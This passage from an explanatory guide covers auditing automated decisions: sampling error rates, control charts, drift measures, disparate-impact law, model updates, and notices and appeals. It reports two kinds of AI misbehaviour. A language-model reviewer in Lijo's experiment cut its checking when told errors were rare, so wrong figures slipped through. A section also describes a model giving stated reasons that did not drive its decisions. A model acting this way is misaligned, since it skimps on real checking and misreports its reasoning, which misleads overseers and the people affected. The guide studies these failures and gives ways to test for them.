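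Favourable decisions can also contain errors that hurt people. A benefits office may grant a claim but pay €40 a month too little, and a lender may approve a loan at too high a rate. The people affected are often pleased with the decision and don't know it should have been better. Checkers also need approvals to compare with refusals. If they read only the refusals, they can't see that a bank refused one applicant and accepted another with the same finances.

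Software should select the cases at random. Staff who choose for themselves may prefer short files, and a team that takes the first 60 cases each morning will rarely see the system's evening decisions.

The company may sample some groups more heavily than others if it corrects for this afterwards. Suppose it checks 500 flagged accounts and finds 423 wrong flags, then checks 1,500 unflagged accounts and finds two frauds. Simply adding these up gives 425 errors in 2,000 cases, or 21%. But flagged accounts make up a quarter of this sample and only 5.85% of all accounts. The correct estimate applies each rate to its own group:

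(423 / 500) × 5,850 + (2 / 1,500) × 94,150 ≈ 4,949 + 126 = 5,075 errors,

or 5.1% of the 100,000 accounts. The 126 missed frauds are a very rough estimate, because two cases are so few that the true number could be anywhere from about 15 to 450.

### How many cases to check

The number of cases depends mainly on how precise the answer has to be. To estimate an error rate *p* to within a margin *e* with 95% confidence, a team needs about

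*n* = 1.96² × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *e*²

cases. For an error rate of 5% and a margin of one percentage point, this is 3.84 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.01², or about 1,825. A margin of two points needs only about 456 cases, while half a point needs about 7,300.

The total number of decisions, *N*, substantially affects the required sample size only when *N* is small. The team can reduce the sample from *n* to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) / *N*), which gives 1,792 cases for 100,000 decisions and 180 for 200 decisions.

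Many procedures could avoid this arithmetic by prescribing a fixed share, such as 10%, but that requires too many checks when there are many decisions and too few when there are few. For 100,000 decisions, it means 10,000 checks. At 15 minutes each, these take 2,500 hours, compared with 448 hours for the 1,792 that would be enough. If ten out of 200 decisions were wrong, a 10% sample of 20 would miss all ten about one time in three. An organisation that makes only 200 significant decisions a month should check all of them, which takes 50 hours, or combine the samples from several months.

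These formulas assume that the checkers are always right. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* (2026), a study of content moderation, compared single trained reviewers with majority votes of three, using experts' answers as the standard. The majority votes scored 3.4 points higher in one policy area and 2.7 points higher in another, on a measure that combines precision with the share of violations found.

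Checkers' mistakes can easily exceed the sampling error. Suppose that 5% of decisions are wrong, and that a checker recognises 80% of the wrong ones but also objects to 3% of the right ones. She will report an error rate of 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 3% = 6.85%. The company could check 1,825 cases to keep the sampling error within one point, but her mistakes would still make the estimate almost two points too high. If three such checkers made independent mistakes and decided each case by majority vote, they would report about 4.7%.

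*Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) shows how to keep checkers independent, though they were checking test data for AI models. Three people judged each of 400 items, drawn at random from 6,913, without seeing the model's answer or each other's, and discussed their disagreements only afterward. But the checkers took the original labels as correct, so they couldn't find errors in them. Similarly, a fraud team that accepted every login location in the file and checked only the conclusion would miss any wrong locations.

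### Claims that no review is needed

Finding no errors in a sample doesn't prove that the system makes none. If a system's error rate is *q*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random cases is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For 300 cases, this chance falls to 5% when *q* is about 1%. A team that finds no errors in 300 random cases can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. The rule of three approximates this limit as 3 / *n*. A single error among the 300 cases would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

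In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) applies this rule to claims that nobody needs to check an AI system's work. He first calculates the error rate below which checking takes more time than it saves. In his example, a checker takes five minutes on average to find an error and ten minutes to repair it, while a missed error wastes 600 minutes. The threshold is therefore 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%, and it takes 352 cases in a row without an error to show that the system is below it.

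In the paper's experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5, a language model, checked financial briefs drafted by a smaller model, and a program compared the figures with company filings. No humans reviewed the briefs. The drafting model made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs, which puts its error rate below 2.1%. Under the costs given in the reviewer's instructions, checking was worthwhile only if the error rate exceeded 4.5%, so Lijo concludes that the review could have been skipped. He admits that treating the 140 briefs as independent is generous, because they came from only 20 sets of filings.

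In another part of the experiment, 30% of the drafts contained a planted error. No wrong figure got through when Lijo told the reviewing model the true rate. When he told it the rate was 3%, it checked far less, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. This doesn't show how people would behave, but a deployer that uses a language model as a checker should be careful about sharing the supplier's accuracy claims with it.

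The rule is mathematical and holds for both people and machines, provided that the checks are correct and the checked cases resemble future ones. These conditions are harder to meet for decisions about people than for financial briefs, because no filing contains the right answer and fraudsters change their methods. The count should also restart with each new version of the model.

A company can abuse the rule by testing until it gets the result it wants. If the true error rate is 1%, a sample of 300 decisions has only about a 5% chance of containing no errors. But a company that checks a new sample every month for a year has a 45% chance of finding at least one with no errors, which it could then present as proof.

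The invented fraud screen falls far short of this standard. Even among the 350 accounts with the highest scores, 30 belong to honest customers, so a check of 300 of those accounts would find about 26 errors.

### An alarm for the flag rate

Checking samples takes weeks, but some faults need a response the same day. A control chart plots a figure, such as the daily flag rate, against upper and lower limits and raises an alarm when the figure goes outside them.

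The invented screen checks about 3,333 accounts a day and normally flags 5.85% of them, or 195. Chance alone moves this figure from day to day. Its standard deviation, which measures the usual distance from the average, is

√(0.0585 × 0.9415 / 3,333) ≈ 0.41 percentage points.

The usual limits are three standard deviations on either side, here roughly 4.6% and 7.1%. The alarm therefore goes off when 154 or fewer accounts are flagged, or 236 or more. Chance alone sets it off about once a year. A company that runs 20 such charts for different products and regions should expect a false alarm every two or three weeks, and staff may stop taking them seriously.

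Real flag rates usually vary more than this formula predicts, because people spend differently at weekends and on paydays. The company should therefore watch the chart for a couple of months before relying on the limits. If rates differ by day of the week, it should compare each day with the same day in other weeks.

A daily chart detects sudden breakdowns well but small, lasting changes poorly. If the flag rate rose to 6.5%, the screen would flag about 650 more customers a month, but the chance of an alarm on any given day would be only about 9%. A second chart of weekly totals, with limits of about 5.4% and 6.3%, would usually catch the change within a week or two.

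The chart also misses the routine wrong flags and faults that barely change the flag rate. When fraud became half as common in the earlier example, precision fell to 8.3% but the flag rate fell only to 5.4%, so the daily alarm would not go off on about 49 days out of 50.

Opposite changes in different groups can also cancel out. Suppose a fifth of customers are under 25, and their flag rate rises from 5.85% to 9.85% while everyone else's falls to 4.85%. The overall rate is still 5.85%. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, warn of the same problem in credit scoring, where analysts who look only at the average risk can wrongly conclude that nothing has changed. Separate charts for large groups would reveal the change in this example but would also produce more false alarms.

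### Measuring drift before the results are in

A lender that wants to know whether its forecasts are still accurate may have to wait a year to see who defaults. Banks therefore also check whether today's applicants resemble the people on whose records the developers built the model. Their usual measure is the population stability index (PSI). It divides people into groups and compares each group's share then, *q*, with its share now, *p*:

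PSI = sum over all groups of (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p* / *q*).

If no share has changed, the index is zero. For the invented company, the groups might be accounts of different ages.

| Age of account (invented) | Share at approval | Share now | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 20% | 30% | 0.041 |
| 1 to 5 years | 50% | 45% | 0.005 |
| Over 5 years | 30% | 25% | 0.009 |
| All accounts | 100% | 100% | 0.055 |

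By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small one, and anything higher a substantial one. The company would conclude that nothing substantial had changed. But if the screen wrongly flags 15% of honest customers with new accounts and 2.5% of the others, the increase in new accounts has raised the average from 5% at approval to 6.25%, or about 1,240 more honest customers wrongly flagged a month. The flag chart would catch this change, because the overall flag rate would rise to about 7.1% and set off the alarm roughly every second day.

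Du Pisanie and colleagues explain that the rule of thumb also doesn't account for the number of people and groups compared. With 100 people in ten equal groups, the index exceeds 0.1 about a third of the time by chance. With 100,000 people, even 0.01 is far more than chance would produce, though it may not matter in practice. The index also becomes infinite if a group is empty in one of the two periods, so analysts have to merge very small groups.

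Analysts can't tell from the index why the shares changed, either. Du Pisanie and colleagues give the example of a scorecard that treats people with several recent credit enquiries as risky. If a new lender looks up everybody for a marketing campaign, the whole population seems riskier, although nobody's finances have changed. Risk can also change while the inputs look the same, as when fraudsters learn to imitate ordinary customers, and only investigating real cases can reveal that.

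Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest a simpler measure for managers, which adds up the smaller of the two shares in each group. In the invented example, the old and new populations overlap by 20% + 45% + 25% = 90%. This number is easier to explain than 0.055, but the measure misses the same things.

### Comparing groups

The best-known test for unequal treatment comes from US federal law against discrimination at work, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) enforces. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978, reproduced in EEOC (2024), compare each group's selection rate with the highest group's rate. A rate below four fifths (80%) of the highest is generally evidence of "adverse impact", an unequal effect that the employer then has to justify.

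Suppose an employer's software invites 60 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women to an interview. The women's invitation rate is 80% of the men's, exactly at the threshold. If the software had invited one fewer woman, the ratio would be 78%, which would count as evidence of adverse impact.

In small samples, one applicant's result often decides whether the ratio falls below 80%, and it should not. With 25 men and 25 women, the same rates mean 15 and 12 invitations, so one fewer invitation for a woman would put the ratio below 80%. Even if the software treated both groups alike, this would happen more than a third of the time in samples of that size. With 1,000 men and 1,000 women, a gap between 60% and 48% is almost certainly real. When the numbers are too small, the guidelines allow evidence from a longer period or from similar use elsewhere. A smaller gap can also count under the guidelines if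 it is both statistically and practically significant.

The four-fifths rule is a poor guide for rare harms, such as wrong flags from the fraud screen. If the screen wrongly flagged 5% of honest customers in one group and 10% in another, 95% and 90% of them would not be flagged. The second rate is almost 95% of the first, well above the required 80%, so the screen would pass even though honest customers in the second group were twice as likely to be flagged. The company should instead compare the rates of wrong flags and apply the limit from its impact assessment, which is 1.5 times the rate for all honest customers.

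### The US federal position on disparate impact

The four-fifths rule may soon lose its official status. In 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop enforcing liability for disparate impact, and the EEOC has since done so, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Opinion Finds EEOC Disparate Impact Liability Guidelines Unconstitutional* (2026). In June 2026 the Justice Department issued an opinion that the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines are unconstitutional to the extent that they hold employers liable for unequal effects regardless of intent.

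On 16 October the EEOC sent the White House a final rule to withdraw the interpretive parts of the guidelines, which probably include the four-fifths rule, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. The EEOC planned to publish the rule in November, to take effect in January 2027, but apparently had not published it by early December.

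Credit regulation has moved the same way. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its equal credit rules, effective 21 July 2026. Such claims remain possible for home loans under the Fair Housing Act (Mondaq, *CFPB’s Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement*), and lenders may not deliberately use a neutral-looking criterion as a stand-in for race or sex (National Law Review, *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*). The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate impact in August (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). Two organisations sued over the credit rule on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

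Job applicants can still sue over disparate impact under the Civil Rights Act. States also have their own laws, and Illinois prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect. An employer would not be safer if it stopped measuring differences in outcomes between groups. National Law Review's *Federal Enforcement of Disparate Impact Is Receding* (2026) explains that federal agencies now treat statistics on these differences as possible evidence of intentional discrimination, so an employer needs to know about a gap and be able to explain it.

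However, employers may have to collect the figures on their own initiative. On 9 November the EEOC sent the White House another rule, which would end the yearly reports that break down staff by race and sex. Larger employers have filed these reports for nearly 60 years, according to Duane Morris' *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026).

### When the supplier updates the model

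A supplier's update can suddenly change all of these figures. Online services often let customers choose between the latest version of a model and a fixed one. For significant decisions, the deployer should request the fixed version by number and log the version number returned with each score. It should also treat its own changes to a prompt or threshold as new versions.

When the company runs an update on its standing test set of past cases, it should compare the old and new versions' answers case by case, because totals can hide large changes. Suppose the set contains 1,000 honest customers, and the old version wrongly flags 50 of them while the new one flags 52. The total rises by only 2, but if the new version clears 28 of the original 50 and flags 30 others, the outcome changes for 58 people. In real use, that would be about 5,700 honest customers a month.

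The changes may still be acceptable, but the company should check who the 30 people are before deciding. If most of them have recently moved abroad, the update has created a new fault. With a language model, the testers should first run the old version twice and count how many answers change by chance.

An update can also shift every score. If the new version scores every account 0.02 higher, a threshold of 0.90 catches accounts that used to score 0.88. The company would have to set the threshold again, based on the harm each kind of error does, before the new version goes live.

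In the invented example, the head of payments fraud might have to renew her approval of the screen if its rate of wrong flags rises by more than one percentage point, or if more than 3% of the test cases get a different outcome. The update exceeds the second limit. If she approves it, the new version can first run in the background and then be used for decisions on a small share of accounts, while the old version stays available.

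A standing test set goes out of date because it contains last year's frauds. The company can replace a fifth of the cases every quarter and keep the rest to compare results over time. It should not give the cases to the supplier, who could tune the model to them and make the next version look better than it is. The company should also run the set every week, in case the supplier changes a supposedly fixed version.

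### Trigger levels

An alarm protects people only if a specific person has to respond to it. For each signal, the company should decide before launch what level triggers an alarm, who must respond and what they should do first, because nobody is yet under pressure to explain away a bad figure.

Each trigger has its own rate of false alarms and misses. If investigators check 200 random flags a month, they will normally find about 31 frauds, but only about 17 if precision has fallen to 8.3%. A trigger set at 22 frauds or fewer will go off by chance about one month in 20 when precision hasn't changed, and will catch the fall more than nine times out of ten. Because some alarms will be false, the first step should be to check a second sample, followed by a pause if it confirms the result.

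The table lists triggers for the invented screen. It includes seeded cases and appeals because reviewers' mistakes and customers' objections can reveal faults that the other figures miss. The limits would need adjusting after the first few months.

| Signal (invented fraud screen) | Trigger level | Who must act | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily flag rate | Below 4.6% or above 7.1% | Fraud operations manager | Look for the cause the same day |
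| Weekly flag rate | Below 5.4% or above 6.3% | Head of payments fraud | Order an extra random sample |
| Frauds among 200 random flags | 22 or fewer in a month | Head of payments fraud | Check 200 more, and pause the screen if they confirm the result |
| Known frauds that the screen missed | More than 130 in a month | Head of payments fraud | Have analysts compare them with past frauds |
| PSI of any main input | 0.1 or more | Fraud analysts | Explain the change within a week |
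| PSI of any main input | 0.25 or more | Head of payments fraud | Renew or withdraw approval |
| Wrong flags in any large group | More than 1.5 times the overall rate | Head of payments fraud | Send that group's flags to a second reviewer |
| Weekly run of the standing test set | More than 3% of outcomes changed | Head of payments fraud | Return to the last approved version |
| Honest seeded cases that reviewers recognise | Below 70% in a month | Fraud operations manager | Cut the daily caseload and look for the cause |
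| Successful appeals | Twice the usual monthly number | Head of complaints | Look for a shared cause, and pause the screen if there is one |
| Cases waiting for review | More than 400 | Fraud operations manager | Stop suspensions and hold only large payments |
| Decisions with an incomplete log | Any | Fraud operations manager | Repair the log and review those cases by hand |

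## Telling people about decisions and letting them appeal

Successful appeals can alert a company to a fault only if people know that the company has made a decision about them, understand why, and can reach someone able to change it. In the invented example, a customer whose card stops working at a supermarket till may not know that the company made a decision, why it did, or whom to contact.

The table compares what the main laws require, including two not mentioned earlier. The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo, and California's SB 947 covers dismissal and discipline by employers.

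| Rule | What the organisation must tell people | What people can demand | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU GDPR, Articles 13–15 and 22(3) | That it makes solely automated decisions, and how they work | An explanation, human intervention, and a chance to state their view and contest the decision | In application |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Information about the decision | Human intervention, and a chance to make representations and contest the decision | In force; guidance in draft |
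| EU AI Act, Articles 26 and 86 | That it uses a high-risk system | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | With the high-risk list, from 2 December 2027 |
| EU Platform Work Directive | How its systems monitor and manage them, and written reasons for a suspension | An explanation, and a review with a reply within two weeks | Due in national law by 2 December 2026; most countries are late |
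| US credit law | That it refused them, usually within 30 days, with the main reasons or how to get them | Correction of errors in their credit report | In force |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | That it uses the system, and its role in a bad outcome within 30 days | Correction, and human review where "commercially reasonable" | From 1 January 2027; a court order limits enforcement |
| California's privacy rules | That it will use the system, before it does so | An explanation, and an opt-out or sometimes an appeal instead | From 1 January 2027 |
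| California, SB 947 | That it relied mainly on a system to dismiss or discipline them, and whom to contact | Access to their data | From 1 July 2027 |

### Notice before use

Advance notice helps people who can still do something about the decision, such as applying elsewhere or checking their records. It does little for anyone else, and organisations can easily put it where few people will see it. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), a company can meet the notice requirement with a prominent link near the place where customers deal with it.

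Advance notice is more useful to people who work through an app, because the same system makes decisions about them every day. Platforms must tell them about automated management by their first working day, and again whenever a change could affect their working conditions, according to Mondaq's *A Deep Dive Into The EU Platform Work Directive*.

Most of the EU's estimated 43 million platform workers can't yet rely on the directive. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia adopted it in time, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) reports that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft law by late November. A directive binds governments, so a driver in Germany generally can't enforce it against a private platform until Germany adopts it, though she still has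 her rights under the GDPR.

California also gives people a right to opt out by asking a business not to use the system to decide about them. A business need not offer this if it lets people appeal to someone who meets California's test of knowledge, analysis and authority. Many businesses will probably prefer appeals, since only people with bad outcomes file them. Employers also need not offer an opt-out for decisions about hiring or allocating work, although Mondaq notes that they lose this exception if the tool doesn't work for its purpose or discriminates. A rejected applicant may therefore have no right to opt out or appeal under these rules.

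### Notice of a bad outcome

American lenders have had to explain refusals for decades. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the lender must state the specific main reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Saying that she failed to reach the qualifying score isn't enough. This is a good rule for any deployer, because an applicant can't dispute a decision if she is told only that her score was too low.

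Colorado's act requires a plain-language description of the decision and of the system's part in it. The state's attorney general filed proposed rules on 11 August 2026 that would add the principal reasons, "with specificity", and the role of any human reviewers. An organisation with two ways to reach the person would have to send the notice through at least two channels, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026). MultiState's *Colorado Releases Draft Regulations for AI Law and Chatbot Safety Act* (2026) adds that the organisation would have to disclose any missing information that led to the outcome. An applicant could then learn, for example, that an employer rejected her because it never received her certificate.

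Notice within thirty days may be soon enough for a refused loan, but a customer whose account is suspended needs to know at once, before her rent payment fails. The Platform Work Directive sets a better deadline, requiring platforms to give written reasons for suspending an account no later than the day the suspension takes effect.

Colorado's act also excludes fraud prevention, so it probably wouldn't cover the hypothetical fraud screen. The company should send a notice anyway, since the GDPR has no such exclusion and eleven of every thirteen people the screen flags are honest.

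### A refused phone contract

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman, whom the court calls CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet sent her information that made her credit look very good and said it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this did not explain the score. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that Dun & Bradstreet had done enough, although the company had sent nothing more.

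CK went back to court, and the Vienna judges asked the CJEU what she was entitled to. The judges had appointed an expert, who thought she needed her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted her to have a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. If the actual profile differed from what Dun & Bradstreet had told CK, the person profiled, the company had to explain the difference.

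The explanation is mainly meant to help people use their rights under Article 22(3) to state their view and contest the decision. A deployer can therefore test a draft by asking whether the reader would know what to dispute.

Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed that the details were a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a company making this claim must give the information to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see. It also ruled that Austria could not keep a law that generally put trade secrets ahead of a person's access to the information.

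The ruling came more than five years after CK's first victory, and it applies only to decisions that are solely automated. Article 86 of the AI Act will extend the right to an explanation to many decisions that a person makes using a high-risk system, but it gives no right to a new decision. In Britain, the ICO's draft guidance says organisations should tell people the actual outcome and which aspects of their case influenced it. Slaughter and May says that repeating the privacy notice won't be enough.

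### Two explanations of one suspension

Suppose that the screen had suspended the customer in the invented log, who logged in from Lisbon on a new phone shortly after receiving €2,900, and that the company had sent her this message:

> We have suspended your account because our systems detected unusual activity that may breach our terms. For security reasons, we cannot provide further details. You can log in to view your options.

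The customer can't tell what the company suspects or whether a person has looked at her case. She also can't log in, because her account is suspended. A better message would be:

> Our fraud software suspended your account on 3 March at 03:12. Nobody on our staff has reviewed your case yet. The main reasons were a login from Lisbon, a phone you had not used before, and a payment of €2,900 that arrived 41 minutes earlier. Most customers we contact about this have done nothing wrong. You can still receive money, but you can't make payments. If you need money for rent or food, you can call us and we will release up to €300 today. You can appeal by phone, by replying to this letter or at a branch, without logging in. Please tell us whether the trip and the phone were yours and who sent the money. If any of the facts in this letter is wrong, we will correct it and decide again. Someone who took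 no part in the suspension, and who can lift it, will answer by 03:12 on 5 March.

The second message gives a fraudster little help, since he already knows which phone he used. It leaves out the threshold and the weight of each factor, which he could exploit. If the law forbids revealing suspicions, as money-laundering rules sometimes do, the company can usually still tell the customer that the account is suspended and how to appeal.

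### Saying what would have changed the outcome

A counterfactual explanation tells people what would have had to be different for them to get another result. To find one, the company changes an input, reruns the same version of the model and checks whether the score crosses the threshold. The company doesn't have to reveal or even understand the formula. The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could accept this kind of explanation.

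For the suspended customer, the results might look like this.

| Change to the input (invented) | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93 | Suspended |
| Her usual phone | 0.87 | Account stays open |
| A payment of €1,500 | 0.88 | Account stays open |
| A login from her home town | 0.91 | Suspended |

The company could truthfully tell the customer, "Had you used your usual phone, we would not have suspended your account." It could truthfully say the same about the payment, so if it mentions only one, it can pick whichever is less embarrassing. Neither explanation would tell her that the Lisbon location raised her score, because changing the location alone would not have changed the outcome. If the location was wrong, she would not know to correct it. The company should therefore list the main factors as well as one or two counterfactuals.

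Counterfactuals can also mislead people who treat them as advice. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that she would have got the loan with €200 more income a month. She takes a better-paid job and applies again, but the model marks her down for having a new employer, or the lender has changed the model in the meantime. The lender's statement was correct only if everything else stayed the same, and the lender should say so or promise to honour the statement for a fixed period.

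A counterfactual explanation can describe a model accurately without justifying the rule the model applies. For example, "Had you lived in another district, we would have approved you" gives the applicant a good reason to challenge the model's use of addresses.

### Reasons written by a language model

Suppose an employer's language model rejects an applicant with the explanation "She lacks customer service experience." The model can produce a plausible reason whether or not that reason affected the result. The real cause may have been a gap in her CV that the explanation doesn't mention.

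The employer can test whether the model's stated reasons are accurate using 100 rejected CVs for which the model gave lack of customer service experience as the reason. The employer adds two years of that experience to each CV and runs it through the model several times, because answers vary. If 85 applicants are still rejected, lack of experience wasn't the deciding factor for them, though it may have been one of several. The employer then restores the original CVs and fills only the employment gaps. If 60 applicants now get interviews and the model never mentioned gaps, passing on its stated reasons would mislead people.

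In April 2026, the Dutch data protection authority (AP) published a consultation draft on the right to an explanation. According to Mondaq, the draft suggests that it may be practically impossible to make lawful automated decisions with an opaque language model. Mondaq calls this one of the strictest positions so far and argues that laws generally don't demand perfect explanations. A business can still describe the data, its policies, the model version, how it validated the model and the opportunities for human review.

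An auditor can use that information, but a rejected applicant can't learn from it what counted against her. The AP's view fits the CJEU's ruling better, at least when the language model itself makes the decision. Colorado's proposed rules take a similar approach, and Fisher Phillips warns employers that they won't be able to use a tool for employment decisions there if its supplier can't give the main reasons for an individual result.

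An employer can avoid much of the problem by using the language model only to extract facts, such as years of experience and qualifications, and then applying a published rule to them. The reasons for each decision then come from the rule. Applicants should also see the extracted facts, because some may be wrong.

### Correcting the data

The GDPR lets people see their data and have errors corrected. Colorado's act also lets people correct their data, but not opinions, predictions or scores. Under a rule like Colorado's, the suspended customer could correct a wrong login location, but not the score of 0.93 that resulted from it.

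Correcting the record doesn't help her unless the company also decides again. It should rerun the model with the corrected data, have a person consider the result, and tell her what it changed and whether the outcome is different. It also has to correct the error at its source. If the wrong location comes from a supplier's feed, the next update could restore the error and lead to another suspension.

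Errors can spread to other organisations. If a credit bureau has mixed up two people with the same name and a lender corrects only its own file, other lenders can still refuse the applicant for the same reason. The GDPR generally requires an organisation that corrects data to tell everyone it shared the data with. In the United States, consumers can dispute an entry with the bureau, which usually has 30 days to investigate.

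### Getting a new decision

Colorado's act has one of the clearer definitions of meaningful human review. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, consider the available primary evidence, understand the system's limits and main factors, and not default to its output. But a deployer must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", which could become an excuse to skip it in high-volume work, where rushed decisions are most likely. Proposed rules would strengthen the reviewer's independence, according to Ogletree Deakins (2026). According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), people can't sue under the act, and until 2030 the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a violation before acting.

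Other laws require a person to act earlier. Under the Platform Work Directive, a human must make any decision to suspend or end a worker's account. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber under the GDPR for its automatic blocks, which would also breach the directive.

SB 947, which California's governor signed on 30 September 2026, forbids employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result. National Law Review lists personnel files, work samples and interviews with witnesses among the evidence that person may use. But the law also allows the data that went into the system, so a manager could confirm a false accusation of lateness by checking the same faulty clock records that led to it. An employer that wants to prevent wrongful dismissals should require at least one independent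 source and hear the employee's side first.

### The errors that appeals miss

In its original form, the invented screen suspends everyone it flags, including 4,950 honest customers a month. An earlier example assumed that 40% of them complained, but a formal appeal takes more effort, so suppose that only 10% file one. If 80% of those 495 appeals succeed, they reveal 396 mistaken suspensions. The other 4,554 remain undetected, because 4,455 customers never appealed and 99 lost their appeals.

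Suppose also that 45 of the 900 fraudsters appeal and all of them lose. The company then receives 540 appeals and reverses 396 suspensions, or 73% of those appealed. Those reversals are only 6.8% of all 5,850 suspensions. Neither figure is close to the true share of wrong suspensions, which is 84.6%.

In the United States, Medicare Advantage insurers often require prior authorization, meaning they must approve a treatment before they will pay for it. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), from the health research organisation KFF, reports that insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests in 2024, or 7.7%. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

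The 80.7% covers only denials that were appealed, so it isn't the share of all denials that were wrong. Multiplying the two percentages shows that insurers reversed about 9.3% of all denials on appeal. They upheld another 2.2%, and nobody appealed the remaining 88.5%. If the appeals were decided correctly, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 9.3%, if every unappealed denial was right, to 97.8%, if every one was wrong. The appeals can't narrow this range because people choose which denials to appeal, and they are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case or a doctor who will help.

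The latest figures, for 2025, are even harder to interpret. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) found that the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of standard requests and reversed 67% of appealed denials. The reversal rate ranged from 40% at Kaiser Permanente to over 90% at Centene. Insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals, so the 2024 calculation can't be repeated for 2025. The figures also don't prove that denials rose and reversals fell, because the 12% and 67% cover only standard requests, and the 2025 analysis leaves out smaller insurers and weights results by enrolment.

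Estimating the error rate requires a random sample, as it did for the fraud screen. The US health department's Office of Inspector General checked 250 randomly chosen prior authorization denials from one week in June 2019. Its report, *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, estimates that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. More than 80% of appeals succeeded that year, so using the appeal success rate as the error rate would have overstated it about sixfold. The comparison is rough, because an appeal can also succeed when a doctor supplies a document that was missing from the original request.

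A very high reversal rate is still a reason to investigate. In June 2024, 19 insurers denied 12% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of these denials and won 95% of the time, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*. NaviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that tied its staff's targets to an algorithm, processed half of all the requests and denied 14% of them. Insurers reversed 97% of the naviHealth denials that patients appealed. These figures don't directly measure how the algorithm performed, because they cover admissions and the algorithm estimated length of stay. Reversal rates were much lower for two other kinds of care, at 36% for long-term care hospitals and 43% for inpatient rehabilitation, according to the American Hospital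 Association.

### Whether to pause the decision

Keeping a decision in force during an appeal harms honest people until somebody answers the appeal, but suspending every appealed decision lets people who know the decision was right appeal to gain time. The deployer should compare the two harms for each kind of decision. A benefits office can usually keep paying a claimant for another two weeks and get the money back if she loses, but if it stops paying and she is evicted, she may be unable to recover.

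A fraudster who regains full access could empty the account within minutes, so the invented company might release only €300 per appeal. If this halves the €400 of harm that a wrongful suspension does, it prevents €99,000 of harm a month across 495 honest customers. If each fraudster who appeals takes the full €300, the arrangement is worthwhile as long as fewer than 330 fraudsters appeal each month. The company should track how many do, because fraudsters will learn about the payment.

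### Deadlines and staff

A single deadline for all appeals is too slow for people with urgent cases. Medicare Advantage sets two deadlines for its initial decisions: 72 hours for urgent requests and, since January 2026, seven days for standard ones. A fraud team could promise to answer appeals within a day when wages are at stake and within two days otherwise. If it receives 540 appeals a month and each takes 30 minutes, the work takes 270 hours, so the team needs two or three people to meet those deadlines.

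The company also has to decide what happens when it misses a deadline. If the account stays suspended, the company loses nothing by being late. Reopening the account automatically, with a limit on large payments, gives managers a reason to provide enough staff.

### Who hears the appeal

The person who hears an appeal should be someone who did not make the first decision and does not report to anyone whose results depend on it. In the invented company, the head of complaints should hear appeals. Like any second reviewer, she should not see the first conclusion before reaching her own, but she does need the customer's new evidence.

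An outside check may make internal appeals more careful. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial on appeal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed care plans, which cover people with low incomes, and plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace have no such automatic review. In 2025, Medicare Advantage insurers reversed 67% of appealed denials, compared with 47% for Medicaid managed care plans and 43% for marketplace plans. The inspector general has suggested that automatic review could help explain the gap, according to KFF, but the patients and treatments also differ, so this is only weak evidence. Automatic referral also means that a sick or discouraged person doesn't have to appeal twice.

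### People who can't use the online form

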